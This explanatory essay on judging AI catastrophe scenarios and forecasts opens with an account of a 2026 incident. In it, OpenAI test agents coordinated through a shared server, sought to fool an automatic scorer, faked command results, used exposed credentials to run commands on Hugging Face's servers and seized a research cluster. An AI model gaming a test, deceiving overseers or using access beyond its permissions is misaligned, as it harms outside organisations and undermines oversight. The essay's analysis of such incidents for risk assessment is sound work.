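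The sandboxes shared an internal server for installing software. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an agent stuck on an impossible task began leaving messages there on 8 July. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the server as a message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. They divided the work and shared their results. Within hours they could work out the hidden text without solving the tasks, but they expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained that way, so they looked for ways to fool it.

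Some agents went looking for clues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 10 July one of them found login credentials that users had left exposed on the internet. By the next day agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 eventually took part. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. Agents also attacked OpenAI's network and gained administrator control of a research cluster on 19 July. A security alert that day prompted OpenAI to begin stopping the test runs.

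The two main accounts differ on the motive. METR thinks the agents mostly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives looking up solutions online as a main motive. Either way, the agents were trying to cheat on a test, and they gained nothing by it because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how they had obtained the text. So a scenario in which agents break into outside systems doesn't need to give them grand ambitions.

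There had been warnings. An OpenAI team saw agents using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. They had the server rebuilt, which erased the old board, and the tests resumed. Agents had a new board by 8 July.

### Which links the incident supports

| Link | What happened | Support for the link |
|---|---|---|
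| Isolated agents coordinate | About 1,200 agents shared messages, and many divided up work | Strong, for these models and this setup |
| Agents knowingly cross boundaries | Agents noted that the attack was outside their task, then joined it | Strong |
| Agents deceive the people overseeing them | About 7% of the transcripts METR studied contained faked command results, apparently small tests of ways to fool the scorer | Weak |
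| People cannot stop the agents | Hugging Face cut off access, and OpenAI stopped the runs | Some evidence against it, at this scale |
| The attack spreads worldwide | Agents entered systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, and a customer's application at a third company | Almost none |
| The damage is permanent | Hugging Face replaced the affected credentials and tightened its controls | None |

Even the strong entries can be misread. METR found that over 90 percent of the 533 agents already established on the board joined the attack, but an analyst would be badly wrong to use that figure as the chance that any AI agent would attack another company. These agents had already spent hours in a group devoted largely to cheating, and board users were a small fraction of all the agents launched. A few agents refused, writing that the attack was clearly unethical.

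For estimating how often such attacks happen, the incident with 700 attackers is closer to a single observation than to 700 independent ones. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation under the same title, attributes only about 5 percent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. An unreleased model was responsible for most of the rest, and its copies were reading one another's messages.

The weak entries partly reflect the limits of the investigation. OpenAI chose the period it covered, which ended on 13 July, before the agents took over the research cluster. The investigation did not cover whether agents had attacked other targets or would have done worse in other circumstances. The investigators also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. The lack of evidence for wider spread is therefore only weak evidence that there was none. Many of the agents'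 runs also ended on 12 July, for reasons METR does not know. Hugging Face did not cut the agents off until the next day, so the evidence of successful containment is less reassuring than it looks.

OpenAI later tested some of the missing safeguards. The instructions and software that surround its public products cut the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Its current monitoring system, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The second result may overstate the system's performance, because OpenAI used hindsight from the incident to improve its monitors during the investigation. Monitoring already existed in July, but OpenAI was not using it on these tests. An analyst who lists monitoring as a barrier should check when people switch it on.

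This example uses invented figures to show how far such an incident should change the estimate for a whole chain. Suppose isolated agents have a 30 percent chance of coordinating and then a 40 percent chance of crossing boundaries. The attack then has a 5 percent chance of spreading worldwide, and the damage then has a 2 percent chance of being permanent. The whole chain has a probability of 0.012 percent. If the incident is ten times as likely when each of the first two links holds as when it fails, the probabilities of those links rise to 81 and 87 percent, and the probability of the chain rises to 0.07 percent.

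This is a sixfold increase, but even if the first two links were certain, the total could not exceed 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1 percent. Raising it further would require evidence about the last two links. The incident might provide a little indirectly, if it shows that companies are generally careless, because carelessness would also make an attack harder to contain. One of the investigators, writing personally on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and perhaps the last. What happened justifies calling it a major warning shot, but calling it perhaps the last is a forecast about links that the incident barely tested.

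### When detail makes a story too convincing

Errors of judgment can distort an estimate even when the evidence is good. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described one of the best-known errors in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations.

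The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion with the suspension. This cannot be right, because every future with both events is also a future with a suspension. In symbols,

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

The forecasters also gave a 30 percent fall in American oil consumption a lower probability (0.22 percent) than the same fall together with a dramatic price rise (0.36 percent).

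Psychologists call this the *conjunction fallacy*. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that because an invasion is a plausible cause of a break in relations, people naturally judge how likely the break would be *if* there were an invasion, and that this higher figure influences their estimate of the two happening together. They warn against using scenarios as the main way to judge probability, but think they are useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible.

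No forecaster in Istanbul saw both versions of a question, so none of them knowingly broke the rule. Readers of scenarios are in the same position, because they usually see the full story without first estimating how likely its ending is. However, Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce the error, so the results do not show how common it is in ordinary work.

A story can also give readers a good reason to raise an estimate, by describing a route they had not considered. Their estimate for the general outcome should then rise too. Someone who reads *AI 2027* and now gives its "race" ending a 10 percent chance must give at least 10 percent to AI killing nearly everyone by any route.

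The remedy is to ask about the parts separately and to use counts instead of percentages. Tversky and Kahneman asked Canadian students what share of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what share were over 55 *and* had had one. The second share cannot be larger, but many students said it was:

| How they asked | Students who made the error |
|---|---|
| Percentages | 65% |
| Percentages, with a separate question on the share of men over 55 | 31% |
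| Numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100 men, with the separate question | 11% |

For the blackout chain, an analyst could ask, "Out of 1,000 major updates, how many would end in a blackout that governments fail to handle together?" and then, "In how many of those would a heat wave have come first?" The second number cannot exceed the first, so the answers are consistent with each other, but both could still be far too high.

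### When many steps make an event look impossible

Breaking a story into steps protects against the conjunction fallacy but can cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too low. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, and gave him at most a 50 percent chance at each. Since 0.5⁶ is 1.6 percent, Silver put the total at about 2 percent. By March 2016 Trump, who went on to win the nomination, had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets implied about 75 percent.

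In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky uses this case to explain how a long list of steps can make almost anything look improbable. The main mistake is to judge how likely each step looks today, instead of how likely it would be if the earlier steps had already happened. A candidate who has survived four stages is stronger than he seemed at the start, just as each failure in the blackout chain made weak oversight more likely. Yudkowsky adds that people who know this rule still adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than experiencing one.

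People also overlook ways the outcome could happen without a given step, and they tend to choose moderate numbers. If each of ten steps really has a 90 percent chance, the chain has a 35 percent chance. Someone who thinks 90 percent sounds overconfident and says 70 percent for each step gets 2.8 percent. A motivated skeptic can lower the result further by adding steps.

To avoid these mistakes, the analyst can describe a world in which the earlier steps have all happened, and explain why they did, before giving a number for the next step. The analyst should combine steps that nearly always happen together and look for other routes for each remaining step. Finally, someone who has not seen the product of the step probabilities should estimate the probability of the whole event directly. If one method gives 5 percent and the other 0.2 percent, the analyst should find which step causes the difference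 before publishing either figure.

Yudkowsky goes too far in recommending that people never use this style of reasoning. The errors come from the numbers people put into the chain rule, not from the rule itself. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a shorter account on the Alignment Forum, allows that Silver's low starting estimate may have been reasonable, since Trump's success surprised many people. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post objected that the word "fallacy" lets people dismiss an estimate without finding a mistake in it. One recalled that the top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a series of forecasting tournaments, used such breakdowns all the time.

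Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate, made in about 30 steps, of whether doctors could one day revive people frozen after death. Kaufman responded in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He had already made a simpler version without the steps he thought very likely to succeed. Removing those steps was a better response to the problem than abandoning the method.

Listing many alternative routes has the opposite effect from listing many steps. Twenty independent routes with a 5 percent chance each give a 64 percent chance that at least one leads to catastrophe. At 1 percent each, the chance is 18 percent. Few people can reliably tell a 1 percent risk from a 5 percent risk, so a long list of routes can make a catastrophe look likely on very little evidence.

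### What forecasting tournaments found

A tournament in 2022 tested whether discussion could bring people's estimates of existential risk closer together. It had 169 participants, made up of 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. "Catastrophe" meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The first two rows give the main results from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*:

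| Median estimate for the period to 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The two groups' forecasts differed about twofold on catastrophe, sixfold on extinction and eightfold on extinction from AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion, even though participants could earn money by persuading others.

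Part of the disagreement about AI was over an early link in the chain, the arrival of human-level AI. In a separate survey, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.225 percent, but at about 1 percent if human-level AI arrived by 2070. That was still well below the experts' 3 percent, so the groups must also have disagreed about what such AI would do.

Neither group was a neutral sample. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk very seriously, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Question wording can matter even more than who is asked. In a related survey, the public's median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million when the researchers asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples. Experts are probably less sensitive to wording, but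 nobody has measured how much less. The estimates also exclude permanent disempowerment, because everyone could survive it.

By 2025 the organizers could score 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
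| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. But the experts also overestimated progress in climate technology, predicting that machines would remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. One explanation is that the experts expected fast progress everywhere, so they were closer to the truth where it occurred. Across all the scored questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

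We cannot tell from these scores whose view of extinction is right. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. Individual participants also failed to beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, which is a good reason to combine estimates. The AI scores justify raising the probability of links in a chain that depend on rapid AI progress, but they provide little evidence on whether capable AI would kill everyone.

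*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a newer panel's forecasts of AI's time horizon on software tasks at the end of 2026, at 80 percent reliability. When the survey opened in April, the record was 1.5 hours. Experts and superforecasters agreed closely, with median forecasts of 3.4 and 3.5 hours respectively. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours, close to both medians with more than seven months of the year left.

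### Validation, coverage and updating

It will be decades before anyone can check estimates for 2100 against what happened, and every model of global catastrophe has the same problem. An insurer can compare a flood model with flood records. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out that catastrophic AI risk has no such record, and that people build the models to help prevent the catastrophes that would provide one. The 22 experts at the workshop did not solve this problem, but they suggested partial checks.

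One way to check an analysis is to test parts of its model by experiment. AI companies already run trials that measure how much AI helps novice hackers complete a challenge. If an analyst assumes that AI doubles novices' success rate, but the rate rises only from 20 to 25 percent in a trial, the analyst has to correct that link regardless of the rest of the chain. Such tests may become harder as AI becomes part of ordinary attacks, because there will be fewer attacks without AI for comparison. Public databases of software vulnerabilities also rarely record whether AI played a part.

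Frequent minor events can also test a model of rare major ones. If a model predicts one serious sandbox escape per year and ten happen, a year is enough to show that the model is almost certainly wrong. The check works only if companies report their escapes. Agents were already using an unauthorized message board at OpenAI in May 2026, but outsiders could not have counted this incident until the company disclosed it.

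An analyst can also test the model's stability by running a sensitivity analysis and by checking whether the most important inputs remain the most important when different experts supply the numbers. A model that fails these tests is too fragile to rely on, but one that passes may still be wrong, because the fault may lie in something that nobody varied. For example, the Stanford model would show little recovery from combined disasters under many different inputs, because its designers had allowed very little rebound.

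*Coverage* is the share of possible scenarios that an analysis includes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* finds no objective standard for when a set of scenarios is large enough. A method that biologists use to count animals could give a rough estimate of coverage. Suppose one team lists 40 scenarios and another, working separately, lists 30, with 20 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios. If it also found half of all scenarios, there are about 60, and the two teams together have missed ten. The real number missed is probably larger, because teams that read the same books tend to miss the same scenarios.

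An analysis also goes out of date as attackers and defenders adapt. Workshop participants generally agreed that an analysis should be updated when new evidence appears, not only on a schedule. Their examples included a much more capable model, a new kind of attack and the failure of a core assumption. Someone has to watch for these triggers and have the authority to act. A core assumption of OpenAI's tests would have been that agents in separate sandboxes cannot communicate, and it had failed by May. OpenAI has since made its rules for escalating concerns clearer. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

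Current AI practice covers only part of this. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts, counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks mostly rely on tests of what a model can do, which the report warned do not reliably predict how models behave in real use. The European Union's code of practice calls for "state of the art" risk modeling by developers of the most advanced models without defining it. Workshop participants also wanted to bar organizations from auditing a developer that they serve in other ways. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR accepted no payment except free use of OpenAI's models, but OpenAI still defined the period and could redact the report.

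### A checklist of common faults

A reader can spot many faults before checking a single number. The right-hand column gives the correction for each one.

| Fault | Visible sign | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined endpoint | The text uses "catastrophe", "collapse" and "extinction" interchangeably | Define the endpoint and give an example that falls short of it |
| Assumed independence | The analyst multiplies separate estimates and mentions no shared cause | Make each step conditional on the earlier ones, and test a common cause |
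| Missing reactions | Nobody notices, resists or repairs anything | For each link, add who would notice, who could act and how long it would take |
| Built-in result | One assumption, such as no rebound, guarantees the conclusion | Reverse that assumption and report both results |
| Unsupported permanence | The story or graph stops at the worst moment | Name the obstacle to recovery and compare how long it lasts with how long survivors can hold out |
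| Persuasive detail | The full story gets a higher probability than its ending alone | Estimate the ending first, using counts |
| Too many steps | A long row of moderate probabilities gives a tiny product | Merge steps, add other routes and estimate the whole event separately |
| Overstretched evidence | The analyst cites one incident in support of the whole chain | Match the incident to the links it tested, and leave the others unchanged |
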